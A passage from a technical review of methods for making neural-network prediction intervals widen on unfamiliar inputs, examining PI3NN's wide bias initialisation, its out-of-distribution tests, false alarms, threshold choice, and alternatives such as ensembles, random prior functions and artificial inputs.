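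The pattern has exceptions. Digits altered to mislead the network moved its predictions away from the constant, and the network's features for them became larger instead of smaller. In a network that estimated age from faces, blur pushed the predictions towards the constant, but scattered noisy pixels pushed them away. The network predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and the researchers suspect that it responded to the uneven texture as if it were wrinkles. The face dataset was one of only two, out of eight, that involved predicting a continuous quantity.

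The effect of such a drift on interval width depends on what the network outputs. For a network that outputs both bounds and trains on the QD loss, the optimal constant solution is the narrowest interval that contains 95% of all the training targets, which is 3.92 wide for standardised normal targets. Pearce and colleagues' QD intervals averaged 1.25 on the kin8nm data, so a drift to this constant interval would roughly triple their width. Networks that output a mean and a variance should also produce wider intervals, because their optimal constant variance is the variance of all the training targets together. Kang and colleagues observed this increase in predicted variance as the inputs became less familiar.

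The same drift should not widen PI3NN's intervals. The residual networks u and l minimise squared error, so their optimal constant outputs are the average residuals, and the interval returns to about its average width. Meanwhile, f drifts towards the average target. If the targets are standardised and normal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval extends 0.59 either side of the average target and contains only 44% of all targets. The constant QD interval would contain 95% of them, provided that targets for unfamiliar inputs are distributed like those in training.

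This prediction assumes that the data determines the biases after training. Kang and colleagues did not start any network with an output bias of ten times the average output. If part of that initial bias survived training, the intervals would widen as the features shrank, because the output would drift towards the raised bias. In the simplified model, this is unlikely after long training on many points, but possible if training stops early.

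The OOD tests by Liu and colleagues provide little evidence about this drift because none of them involved images or text. Two used networks with one hidden layer and only six or ten inputs, and a third used an LSTM to predict streamflow from three weather variables. In all three, PI3NN's intervals widened on unfamiliar inputs and QD's did not, whereas a drift to the optimal constant solution would produce the reverse.

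## How well interval width flags out-of-distribution inputs

How well PI3NN's intervals flag unfamiliar inputs depends on how much they widen on those inputs and on how many familiar inputs also have wide intervals.

### The confidence score

To turn width into an alarm, Liu and colleagues define a confidence score:

score at x = min(1, mean training width / width at x).

An interval scores 1 if its width is average or less, 0.5 if it is twice the average, and 0.2 if it is five times the average. Suppose the ten machines from the first section are the training set, with a mean width of 20 days. The widest of their intervals, at 30 days, scores 0.67. The thirty-year-old machine with the 100-day interval scores 0.2, and so does the five-year-old machine of the erratic make, because the score depends only on width.

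Scores are capped at 1, so familiar inputs average less than 1 whenever their widths differ. The ten machines average 0.91 because four have wider intervals than average, and the narrower ones cannot score above 1 to offset them. An unfamiliar input whose interval narrows also scores 1, the same as an ordinary familiar input, so the score does not show the narrowing.

The coverage target has little effect on the score. If a higher target raises both of PI3NN's multipliers by half, every interval width and the mean training width also grow by half, so their ratio stays the same. Liu and colleagues expect familiar inputs to score close to 1 and OOD inputs much lower, but they do not propose a threshold for flagging an input as OOD.

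### Ten inputs that shift together

Their artificial test uses the average of the cubes of ten inputs. For the 5,000 training points, the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and the targets include normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the 1,000 OOD points, all ten inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 2 instead of 0. The coverage target is 90% for every method. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

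| Method | Training inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PI3NN, wide start | 0.91 (0.15) | 0.28 (0.08) |
| PI3NN, ordinary start | 0.92 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.18) |
| QD | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.10) |
| PIVEN | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.87 (0.05) |
| SQR | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.98 (0.07) |
| DER | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.94 (0.11) |

A score of 0.28 means the interval is about 3.6 times as wide as the training average, and a score of 0.80 means it is 1.25 times as wide. The two PI3NN rows share the same data, architecture and loss, so the gap between their scores is good evidence that the wide start caused most of the widening. Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods five times with each setting, but they do not say how often they trained PI3NN, so its result may come from a single run.

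After training, intervals on the shifted inputs were about 2.3 ordinary widths wider than with the ordinary start. If that difference is left over from the initial excess of about nine ordinary widths, about a quarter of the excess remained, which is more than the simplified model in the previous section predicts for full convergence.

Liu and colleagues report no error rates for an alarm based on interval width, but their averages and standard deviations limit what those rates could be. In any set of values, at most a fraction 1/(1 + k²) can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean, and the same limit applies below it. A threshold of 0.5 is about 2.7 standard deviations from both wide-start averages. An alarm that flags widths above 0.5 would therefore miss at most 12% of the shifted inputs and flag at most 12% of the training inputs. The true rates are probably lower, since plots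 of the widths show two well-separated groups.

The scores for familiar inputs come from the training points, so the table does not show how new points from the same distribution would score. The shift is also very easy to detect without a network. A point's squared distance from the training average, which here is the sum of its ten squared inputs, exceeds 18.3 for 5% of the training points and for more than 99% of the shifted ones. If only one of the ten inputs had moved by 2, the same rule would catch about a fifth of the shifted points. That subtler shift would be a more informative test of interval width, but Liu and colleagues tested only a shift in all ten inputs at once.

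### Flights from larger airports

The flight-delay test uses records of about two million US domestic flights in 2008. Liu and colleagues sort the airports into four groups by their share of departures, from large hubs with at least 1% to "nonhub" airports with less than 0.05%. They train on 18,000 flights from the smallest airports to predict arrival delays, then test on 20,000 flights from each group. Flights from larger airports tend to cover longer distances and spend more time taxiing, so they should be less familiar the larger the airport.

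| Method | Large hubs | Medium hubs | Small hubs | Smallest airports (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI3NN, wide start | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| PI3NN, ordinary start | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| QD | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| PIVEN | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SQR | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DER | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the wide start, intervals for flights from large hubs are about 4.2 times the mean training width, while familiar flights score about the same with either start. By the same rough calculation as before, nearly a third of the initial excess remained at the large hubs. That is slightly more than in the ten-input test, although the training settings gave reason to expect less. This may be because training stopped long before the limit of 50,000 passes.

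Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary start and all four rival methods fail to identify the shift. This is too harsh on the ordinary start and PIVEN, because their scores also fall as the airports grow. Interval width can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly even when the average scores differ only slightly. If every familiar interval were 10 minutes wide and every unfamiliar one 11 minutes, the scores would be 1 and 0.91, and a threshold of 10.5 minutes would separate the two groups without error. The conclusion looks right for QD and SQR, since their average scores are lowest on the familiar flights.

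The main text and the appendix differ on one of the six inputs. Five are the day of the month, the day of the week, air time, distance and taxi-out time. The sixth is taxi-in time in the main text and departure delay in the appendix. A flight that leaves an hour late usually lands about an hour late, so a network given the departure delay can predict the arrival delay closely and should have narrow intervals. Without that input, most of the delay is data noise. Anyone repeating the test would have to try both versions.

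For the small hubs, detecting a shift in a set of flights is much easier than flagging a single flight. In the published figures, wide-start scores there average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.92 and 0.24 for familiar flights, so one flight's score reveals little about which group it belongs to. But the average over 100 independent flights would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, which would make the shift easy to notice.

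### False alarms from uneven noise

Some of the familiar flights must have very low scores. Because the cap is 1, an average of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.24 is only possible if a minority of flights pull the average down a long way. Both figures fit exactly if 90% of the flights score 1 and 10% score 0.2, which is below the average for large hubs. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but any distribution with these two figures puts between about 4% and 17% of the familiar flights at or below 0.5. An alarm at 0.5 would flag all of them, along with at least 95% of the flights from large hubs. (This calculation trusts the published standard deviations. At least one of them, 1.41 for SQR at medium hubs, must be a mistake, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.)

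The wide start did not cause these low scores. With the ordinary start, the familiar flights have an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.26, which implies that a minority of them also score low. A likely explanation is that some flights from small airports have much less predictable delays than others, and that the residual networks have learned to give them wide intervals.

Suppose the noise is five times larger on a tenth of the familiar inputs, and the networks learn this perfectly. If the other intervals are 10 wide, the noisy inputs have intervals 50 wide, and the mean width is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14. The noisy inputs then score 14/50, or 0.28, the same as the average for the shifted inputs in the ten-input test, even though their intervals are the correct width for their noise. Over all the familiar inputs, the scores average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.22, close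 to the figures for the familiar flights.

The score of the noisy inputs depends on how rare they are as well as on how noisy they are.

| Noise compared with other inputs | 1% of inputs noisy | 10% noisy | 50% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 5 times | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 10 times | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Uneven noise can also hide an unfamiliar input. In the example, suppose the wide start leaves an OOD input near the quiet part of the data with an interval 36 wide instead of 10. Its score is 14/36, or 0.39, so it looks more familiar than the noisy inputs, which score 0.28. The ten-input test could not reveal this problem because its noise was the same everywhere.

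A possible remedy is to keep a copy of the residual networks from PI3NN's first, ordinary training and divide the wide-start width at each input by the width from those networks. This would cancel the noise that both versions have learned, so the noisy familiar inputs would have a ratio of 1 and the OOD input a ratio of 3.6. The remedy assumes that the two versions agree closely on familiar inputs, and Liu and colleagues did not try it.

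### Streamflow in a wet year

Liu and colleagues describe one more OOD test in their appendix. They trained an LSTM on data from 2015 and 2016 to predict daily streamflow in Colorado's East River watershed from precipitation and daily maximum and minimum temperatures. The test year, 2017, was much wetter. All five methods used the same recurrent layers and differed only in how they computed intervals from their output. A plot shows that PI3NN's 95% intervals became much wider in 2017, while those of QD, PIVEN, SQR and DER stayed about as narrow as in training. Liu and colleagues give no scores or error rates with the plot.

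In a 2023 streamflow study, the group examined what appears to be the same event more closely. The study's Rock Creek catchment lies in the same watershed and has the same training years and wet test year, so it should not count as a second confirmation. The intervals were widest around the peak flow from snowmelt, where the network underestimated the flow most. When the researchers projected the LSTM's 128 internal features onto two dimensions, 21 test days lay apart from the rest, and all of them fell within this stretch of wide intervals. This is more direct evidence than an average score that the extra width is linked to unusual inputs. However, the 21 days all come from one snowmelt season, so they amount to little more than a single observation.

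The study also compares several values of c, which the original paper did not, and uses 100 as its default. Interval widths on training days hardly changed with c. In the test year, every large value gave wider intervals than in training, and the largest values gave the widest. The researchers conclude that the exact value matters little, which is fair if the user only wants to see whether the intervals widen. But if widths above a fixed threshold trigger an alarm, c still affects the number of alarms.

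The residual networks take the LSTM's features as inputs, and in a standard LSTM each feature lies between −1 and 1. Even the most extreme weather can therefore push these inputs only a limited distance from the training data, which also limits how wide the intervals can become.

PI3NN correctly found no OOD inputs for the Tennessee stream, in the rain-fed Walker Branch watershed, where the weather in the test years resembled that in the training years. Yet the LSTM badly underestimated the flow after storms. The highest flow in 2003 was 617 litres per second, but the model predicted 194. In 2004 the highest flow was 274 and the prediction was 128. The model had also underestimated some peaks in the training years, so the cause was probably a poor fit to rare events rather than a change in the inputs. A user who took the absence of OOD warnings as a sign of accurate predictions would have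 been badly wrong about the largest flows.

### Measured error rates for flames and images

The same laboratory has published detection rates for PI3NN. *An Out-of-Distribution-Aware Autoencoder Model for Reduced Chemical Kinetics*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, applies it to autoencoders, networks that compress an input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The main application is simulating burning syngas, a fuel made of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Tracking every chemical species takes a lot of computing, so the autoencoder compresses the temperature and the shares of 11 species into two numbers. On flames unlike those it learned from, its reconstructions violated the conservation of chemical elements by up to 20%, compared with less than 1% on familiar states.

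Zhang and colleagues trained on about 1.14 million states from simulations of small, perfectly mixed reactors. The OOD set contained about a million states from a detailed three-dimensional simulation of a turbulent flame. PI3NN estimated an interval for each of the 12 reconstructed quantities. In a simpler test, the autoencoder learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and the OOD set was 10,000 pictures of clothing. Both tests compared PI3NN with a deep ensemble.

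| Test | Method | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing against digits | PI3NN | 75% | 4.7% |
| Clothing against digits | one network predicting mean and variance | 73% | 4.9% |
| Turbulent flame against reactors | PI3NN | 90% | 4% |
| Turbulent flame against reactors | deep ensemble of 20 | 90% | 38% |

PI3NN was clearly better on the flame data, where adding networks to the ensemble had almost stopped helping by 20 networks. On the images, PI3NN only narrowly beat a single network, and an ensemble of two networks detected clothing better than PI3NN.

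These are the most useful figures on how well PI3NN flags out-of-distribution inputs, but it is unclear whether the wide start contributed to them. Zhang and colleagues describe the three networks and the search for the multipliers, but do not mention a large output bias. Their intervals for a one-dimensional cubic function widen outside the data, whereas Liu and colleagues' intervals widened only with the wide start. Zhang and colleagues may have used the wide start without saying so, or the ordinary start may sometimes be enough. The residual networks for the flame data also had tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so the argument about linear pieces of ReLU networks does not apply to them.

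An autoencoder also differs from ordinary regression because it has no data noise. Its target is its own input, so the residuals that PI3NN learns are reconstruction errors, which depend entirely on the input. A wide interval then indicates that the autoencoder reconstructs similar inputs badly. This removes the main source of false alarms described above and probably makes detection easier than in the flight data. The full input was available in both tests, so a simpler method would have been to measure the reconstruction error directly and flag inputs with a large one. Zhang and colleagues do not compare PI3NN with that method.

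### Choosing a threshold

For the images, Zhang and colleagues combined the widths for all 784 pixels into one number and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of that number over the training images. The threshold carried over well to unseen digits, 4.7% of which exceeded it, compared with 5% of the training images. If the networks overfit, it is safer to take the percentile from held-out data.

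This procedure needs no OOD examples, but it controls only the false-alarm rate. The share of unfamiliar inputs it detects depends on which ones appear, and measuring that share requires examples of them. In the two tests above, detection rates were 75% and 90% at similar false-alarm rates.

A user can also use the threshold to withhold predictions. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) calls this selective prediction, in which the model outputs a prediction and its interval only if some measure of uncertainty does not exceed the threshold. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the prediction rate, which is the share of inputs that receive a prediction, should be about 95% on familiar inputs. If it drops to 70% in use, the inputs have probably changed, even if many individual refusals are false alarms.

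The right threshold also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 inputs, and the alarm has the rates that PI3NN achieved on the flame data, it catches 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs but also flags 396 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in five is correct. At the ensemble's false alarm rate of 38%, only about one alarm in 43 would be correct. If each alarm takes an engineer an hour to check, even PI3NN may need a stricter threshold, which would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

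Researchers use the AUROC to compare methods without fixing a threshold. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a wider interval than a randomly chosen familiar one. It depends only on the order of the widths, so it would have shown whether PIVEN's widths could flag OOD inputs well on the flight data despite their small differences. The calculation should use the widths, not the confidence scores, because the cap gives every interval of average width or less the same score.

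Liu and colleagues do not report an AUROC, but the averages and standard deviations again give a minimum for it. For the wide start, the minimum is 0.93 in the ten-input test and about 0.88 for flights from large hubs. For flights from small hubs, it is below 0.5, which is too low to show that interval width detects them better than chance.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm either. In the example with uneven noise, 90% of familiar inputs have intervals 10 wide and 10% have intervals 50 wide. If every OOD interval is 36 wide, it is wider than 90% of the familiar ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold low enough to catch the OOD inputs also flags the noisy 10% of familiar inputs. A user who can accept only 5% false alarms has to set the threshold at 50 or higher, which detects none of the OOD inputs. The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, as in the table above,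 is therefore useful alongside the AUROC.

### Shifts that do not show in the inputs

A trained network computes its interval from the input alone, so no threshold on its width can help when familiar-looking inputs start to have different outcomes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes a real case, in which a low-cost sensor beside an Italian road estimates carbon monoxide from its electrical responses, the temperature and the humidity. The models learn from data recorded before December 2004 and are tested on data from then until spring. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the later readings lie outside the training range, but cold weather and sensor ageing change how the sensor's response relates to the gas.

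Bias initialisation is unlikely to help there, since training narrows the intervals at inputs like those in the training data. Some alarms might still sound, because the combination of readings could be unusual even when each one is within its range. The only reliable way to detect such a change is to measure some true values and compare them with the predictions.

### Tests by other researchers

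Independent evidence on whether wide initial output biases help flag OOD inputs is hard to find. Aretos and Sotiropoulos included no OOD inputs in their comparison, and the flame and streamflow studies come from PI3NN's developers.

Recent work on intervals under distribution shift has concentrated on other methods. The 12 methods that Lawal and colleagues tested in October 2026 include Gaussian processes, ensembles and conformal prediction, but neither PI3NN nor any network whose intervals start wide. One of the 12, a weighted form of conformal prediction, can return an infinite interval, in effect giving no answer. It did so for 98% of the test points in the five datasets where the inputs lay beyond the training range. This is a high detection rate, but the method has an advantage over PI3NN because it uses the whole batch of test inputs, without their true values, before it computes any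 interval. In one of the failed transfers between graph types that Park and colleagues reported, the intervals averaged 0.31 in width and contained only 10% of the targets.

The benchmark would make a good test for PI3NN. Its datasets on concrete, building energy, power plants, yachts and naval engines have test inputs beyond the training range. Liu and colleagues tested PI3NN on these five datasets and four others, but they split the data randomly. Lawal and colleagues split the five by a physical quantity. For concrete, the models train on samples up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older ones. For the power plant, they train on the coolest three quarters of the hours and predict output in the hottest quarter. Running PI3NN several times on each of these splits, with and without the wide start, would show how often interval width flags realistic shifts and how many familiar inputs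 it also flags.

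## Other ways to make intervals widen away from the data

Bias initialisation relies on extra width that training tends to remove. Other methods get extra width from disagreement between networks or from functions that training cannot change, or they include unfamiliar inputs in training.

### Ensembles of interval networks

A single QD network has no reason to widen its intervals where it has no data. Pearce and colleagues therefore train several, which differ only in their random starting weights, and combine their bounds at each input:

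upper bound = mean of the upper bounds + 1.96 × their standard deviation,
lower bound = mean of the lower bounds − 1.96 × their standard deviation.

Suppose three networks predict upper bounds of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 for a familiar input. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the combined bound is 10.2. If they predict 8, 10 and 12 for an unfamiliar input, the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is 2 and the combined bound rises to 13.9.

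Salem and colleagues found that the released code instead divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of networks, which would lower the bound of 13.9 to 12.3. They consider both rules theoretically unjustified, partly because each treats the two bounds separately. Both rules give the wrong width in the earlier example, where data noise is 3 and model uncertainty is 4. The total standard deviation is 5, so a 95% interval should extend 9.8 either side. With 100 networks whose intervals are right for the noise but whose centres scatter with a standard deviation of 4, the published rule gives 1.96 × (3 + 4), or 13.7, and covers about 99%. The code's rule gives 1.96 × (3 + 0.4), or 6.7, and covers about 82%. Under the code's rule, adding networks also shrinks the extra width meant to mark unfamiliar inputs towards zero. Salem and colleagues instead turn each network's interval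 and point prediction into a lopsided normal distribution, average these distributions and take the bounds from the result.

To test the ensemble where data is missing, Pearce and colleagues sampled 50 points between −4 and −1 and 50 between 1 and 4 from the curve 0.02x³, with a noise standard deviation of 0.06. They trained ten QD networks with 50 hidden units each. In their plot, the networks disagree more in the gap between −1 and 1 and beyond −4 and 4. They say this matches intuition but that it is difficult to judge whether the amount of widening is right.

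Coverage is easy to achieve in the gap because the curve moves only from −0.02 to 0.02 there, which is less than the noise. Even an interval that did not widen would have contained nearly all new values. Outside the data, the curve is much harder to predict. A network that continued along the tangent at x = 4 would be off by more than the ordinary half-width of 0.12 once x passed about 4.7. The experiment is reasonable evidence that disagreement grows where data is missing, but it uses a single artificial dataset with one input.

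### When the networks agree without data

The ensemble adds extra width only where its networks disagree. If all three networks extend their upper bounds along the same straight line, the standard deviation stays near zero, however far the line is from the truth. The combined interval is then no wider than a single network's, but the user may trust it more because several networks produced similar bounds.

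*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. If every reward so far has been zero, all the networks in an ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even for situations the program has never met, and their predictions then give it no reason to explore those situations.

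Networks in an ensemble share an architecture, a loss and usually all of their data, so they sometimes give the same prediction away from the data. A weight penalty makes agreement more likely. In the simplified model used earlier, where the hidden features are fixed, the penalty leaves the loss with only one minimum, so networks with the same features end up identical wherever they start. Real networks also differ in their hidden units, which preserves some disagreement. Pearce and colleagues trained each network on a different random sample of the data to increase variety, but this gave worse results in their benchmark. They suspect that this approach would need a much larger ensemble.

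The networks in an ensemble can also disagree too much on familiar inputs. In the flame test, the ensemble produced far more false alarms than PI3NN. Training time grows with the number of networks.

### Random functions that training cannot change

Osband and colleagues make agreement less likely by adding a fixed random function to each network:

output of network k = fₖ(x) + pₖ(x).

Here pₖ is a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights never change. Training adjusts only fₖ to make the sum fit the data. In this example, the target at a familiar input is 3, and each fₖ learns a single correction that applies to all inputs.

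| Network | Prior, familiar input | Correction | Output, familiar input | Prior, unfamiliar input | Output, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The networks make identical predictions where there is data, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 2 where there is none. Training for longer doesn't change this, because the corrections already fit the data.

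The prior functions must vary with the input for this to work. If each were a constant, like the large output bias in PI3NN, the same correction would cancel it everywhere. In very wide networks trained without a weight penalty, keeping the prior function fixed adds little, because a trainable network's own initial output leaves much the same remainder after training. It matters more when there is a penalty, because the penalty then acts only on the correction and leaves the prior function in place, instead of pulling the whole output away from its random start. Osband and colleagues similarly suggest that a separate prior frees the initial weights from serving both as a prior and as a starting point for training.

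For linear models with normal noise, the method provably gives exactly the right Bayesian uncertainty, provided that each network trains on targets with fresh noise added and that the penalty has the right strength. For example, suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and a single observation depends only on the first. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the uncertainty about the first weight falls to about 0.1. The second weight keeps its standard deviation of 1, as does the prediction at any input of unit size that depends only on that weight. The proof does not extend to neural networks, where the learned correction can also cancel the prior function beyond the data. If a ReLU network has learned to offset a prior function that slopes upwards at the edge of the data, it may continue to slope downwards by the same amount beyond the data.

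The user must also choose the size of the prior functions, which sets the width far from the data much as the factor c does in PI3NN. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of uncertainty methods on artificial data, found prior functions crucial for improving on plain ensembles when predicting several outcomes jointly. But it drew its prior functions from the process that generated the data, so they had the right shape and a suitable size, which a user with real data wouldn't know. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) applies the method to networks that predict whole functions, and notes that the members can train in parallel, though each still needs its own trained network as well as the fixed one.

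A variant that takes less compute needs only one fixed random network. A second network learns to copy its outputs at the training inputs, and a large copying error at a new input suggests that the input is unfamiliar. This error is a novelty score, not an interval. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) tested one such method, random network distillation, on image classifiers. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar classes was only 0.53 to 0.71 across four datasets. Like the correction, the copying network can fail by continuing to match the random network where it has no data.

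### Training on artificial unfamiliar inputs

All the methods so far compute their loss only on the training inputs. Adding artificial inputs outside the data lets the user specify the width there directly.

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, create such inputs by adding random noise to the real ones. At each noisy input, they train the network towards a wide normal distribution centred on the original target. The loss is

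error on the real data + γ × distance from the wide distribution at the noisy inputs,

where γ sets the strength of the second term. The wide centre stays at the original target so that the network becomes less certain without giving up its prediction.

Many of the noisy inputs are familiar. If the training inputs are spread evenly between −4 and 4 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 5% of the noisy inputs land outside that range. For the other 95%, the loss encourages high uncertainty where there is plenty of data. Suppose a network that outputs a mean and a variance is trained with this loss, the data noise has a standard deviation of 1, the wide distribution has one of 5, and γ is 0.1. In the middle of the data, the loss is lowest when the network predicts a standard deviation of about 1.8, so intervals for familiar inputs would be 80% too wide. In the models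 they tested, Hafner and colleagues don't directly train the noise estimate to be high on noisy inputs. One model instead encourages high uncertainty about the mean, and another uses a separate output that gives the probability that an input is OOD.

Hafner and colleagues tested the method mainly on active learning, where the model chooses which data points to label next. In a one-input problem, labels were available only in two bands, and the test points lay outside them. Models with the artificial inputs improved steadily, while the others overfitted early. For flight delays, the models started with ten labelled flights, gained ten more at a time and were tested on later flights. The artificial inputs again gave clearly better predictive distributions. With all 700,000 training flights, the benefit vanished. The average negative log-likelihood was 4.38 with and without the artificial inputs,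 and the typical error was 24.7 minutes with them and 24.6 without. Hafner and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when a large training set resembles the test data. That is reasonable, but it means this result doesn't show how the method performs under strong shifts.

In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) place the artificial inputs more carefully, using an estimate of the training inputs' density. They start from real inputs and move them step by step towards lower density, then train the predicted variance at the resulting pseudo-inputs towards a high prior level. They train the mean network beforehand, so the pseudo-inputs cannot worsen its predictions. If the density estimate misses a small cluster of real data, some pseudo-inputs may land there and make the intervals there too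 wide.

They compared the method with ensembles, noise contrastive priors and other methods on 24 regression datasets. Half were altered copies, made by sorting the data by an input variable and putting the middle third in the test set. This is one of the few direct comparisons of these approaches on regression with regions missing from the training data, although it does not include bias initialisation.

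| Method | Best log-likelihood | Lowest error of the mean | Best match between predicted variance and squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same method without pseudo-inputs | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Noise contrastive priors | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes by backprop | 11 | 8 | 8 |

The figures are numbers of datasets, and some of the wins are statistical ties. Bayes by backprop, which learns a distribution over each weight, won most often, though Segonne and colleagues found it unstable on some datasets. Their own method clearly led only on measures of its training objective. They acknowledge that the added uncertainty worsens its log-likelihood, but consider this acceptable in return for safer estimates. The counts combine the altered and unaltered datasets, so readers cannot tell from them whether the pseudo-inputs helped specifically in the missing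 regions.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the artificial ones miss

No set of artificial inputs can cover every unfamiliar one. In the example above, only about one noisy input in 20,000 lands more than 1.5 beyond the edge of the data. Hafner and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that high uncertainty near the edge will spread outwards. Segonne and colleagues observed this in a simple regression example and report that it also held in experiments with more inputs.

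It need not hold, because the width at inputs that the loss does not cover still depends on how the network extrapolates. The small QD network from the earlier section had three possible upper bounds, all equally good at the training input x = 1. Adding an artificial input at x = 2 with a desired width of 1.5 would select 0.9x. But with the lower bound at 0.15x, the interval would then have zero width at x = 0, on the other side of the data, where the other two upper bounds would give widths of 0.9 and 1.9. A second artificial input at x = 0 would prevent this, if the user thought to add it and the network were flexible enough to fit both. With many input variables, artificial inputs would have to cover many more directions.

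Artificial inputs are still more dependable than a large initial bias in the regions those inputs cover, because longer training brings the interval width there closer to the chosen level. The same training may remove what remains of the initial bias.

### A novelty score beside the interval

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compute a separate score for unfamiliarity instead of widening the interval. Their intervals come from SQR, which they use only to measure data noise. The OOD tests of PI3NN used the width of these intervals to evaluate the method, so SQR's failure was to be expected.

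The novelty score uses orthonormal certificates, which are combinations of the features in a trained network's last hidden layer, chosen to be close to zero for all the training data. Each certificate has unit length and is at right angles to the others, which prevents the trivial solution of multiplying every feature by zero. The score is the sum of the squared certificate outputs. A high percentile of the scores on familiar data can serve as the threshold for flagging an input as unfamiliar.

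Suppose a network has two features that are always equal in training. Their difference divided by √2 is a suitable certificate. An input with features 3 and 1 has a certificate output of 1.41 and a score of 2, so it stands out from the training inputs, which all score 0. An input with features 100 and 100 also scores 0, even if no training feature exceeded 5. Linear certificates detect broken relationships between features but can miss extreme values that preserve those relationships. This matters for regression, where unfamiliar inputs often differ from the training inputs only in having larger values, such as higher temperatures. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's theory has the same limitation, because it applies only if the unfamiliar data varies in directions in which the training data hardly varies.

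The certificates add only one linear layer to a trained network. In tests on four image datasets, the researchers trained classifiers on five of the ten classes and used images from the other five as OOD inputs. The certificates' average AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the entropy of the classifier's own predictions. Without the requirement that certificates be at right angles to each other, their average was 0.86. For regression, the researchers show only a plot of an example with one input.

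A separate score avoids the false alarms that noisy but familiar inputs cause when interval width is the only signal. But it does not widen the interval, so a user who looks only at the interval gets no warning. The score and the interval width have different units, and Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz leave how to combine them to later work.

### Using width to decide where to measure next

Wide intervals can also direct the collection of new data. In *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Epistemic Uncertainty Using Prediction Interval-Generation Neural Networks*, Morales and Sheppard (2024) use them to choose which experiment to run next, such as how much fertiliser to apply to part of a field. They train the networks with their dual accuracy-quality-driven loss and, following PI3NN, set the initial output biases so that the bounds start wide.

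Choosing experiments by interval width alone would place many of them where the outcome is merely noisy. Morales and Sheppard therefore check how close nearby observations come to both ends of the interval. Among the neighbours that lie inside their own intervals, they find the smallest distance to the upper bound and the smallest distance to the lower bound, and add the two. For example, if the interval runs from 0 to 10 throughout a neighbourhood, observations at 0.5 and 9.6 give a sum of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so most of the width is probably noise. A single observation at 6 gives 6 + 4 = 10, the full width. If there are no neighbours, the method uses the width itself. They then use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that relates nearby points to each other, to estimate which new measurement would reduce the total most.

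They ran 50 rounds of sampling on three artificial problems with one input each and on a simulated wheat field with four inputs, and repeated each experiment ten times. The score adds up the remaining error in the interval bounds over all rounds, so lower is better.

| Problem | Morales and Sheppard's method | Best of three alternatives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 97 | 113 | 14% |
| Sine with uneven noise | 86 | 106 | 19% |
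| Cosine of x² | 17 | 23 | 26% |
| Simulated wheat field | 497 | 594 | 16% |

The alternatives were a Gaussian process, an ensemble of flexible probability models and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units to make one network behave like several. All the differences were statistically significant. However, the researchers measured each method's error by training a new interval network on the data that method had collected, using the same loss as in their own method. This applies the same test to every method, but it may favour data chosen with the help of such a network.

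Morales and Sheppard did not repeat the experiments with ordinary initialization, so the results do not show whether the wide biases helped. The biases probably matter most for points with no neighbours, because the method relies on width alone only at those points. Elsewhere, the comparison with nearby observations could explain much of the result. That comparison becomes less useful with many input variables, since few points then have close neighbours.

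### The methods compared

The evidence for the methods below comes mostly from different tasks, so the table does not rank them.

| Method | Source of extra width | Networks | Artificial OOD inputs? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias initialisation (PI3NN) | what remains of a large output bias | three, two of them trained twice | no | ten-input test with and without the wide start |
| QD ensemble | disagreement between networks | five to ten in the tests | no | plot of one artificial dataset with a gap |
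| Random prior functions | fixed random functions | one trained and one fixed per member | no | proof for linear models; better joint predictions on artificial data |
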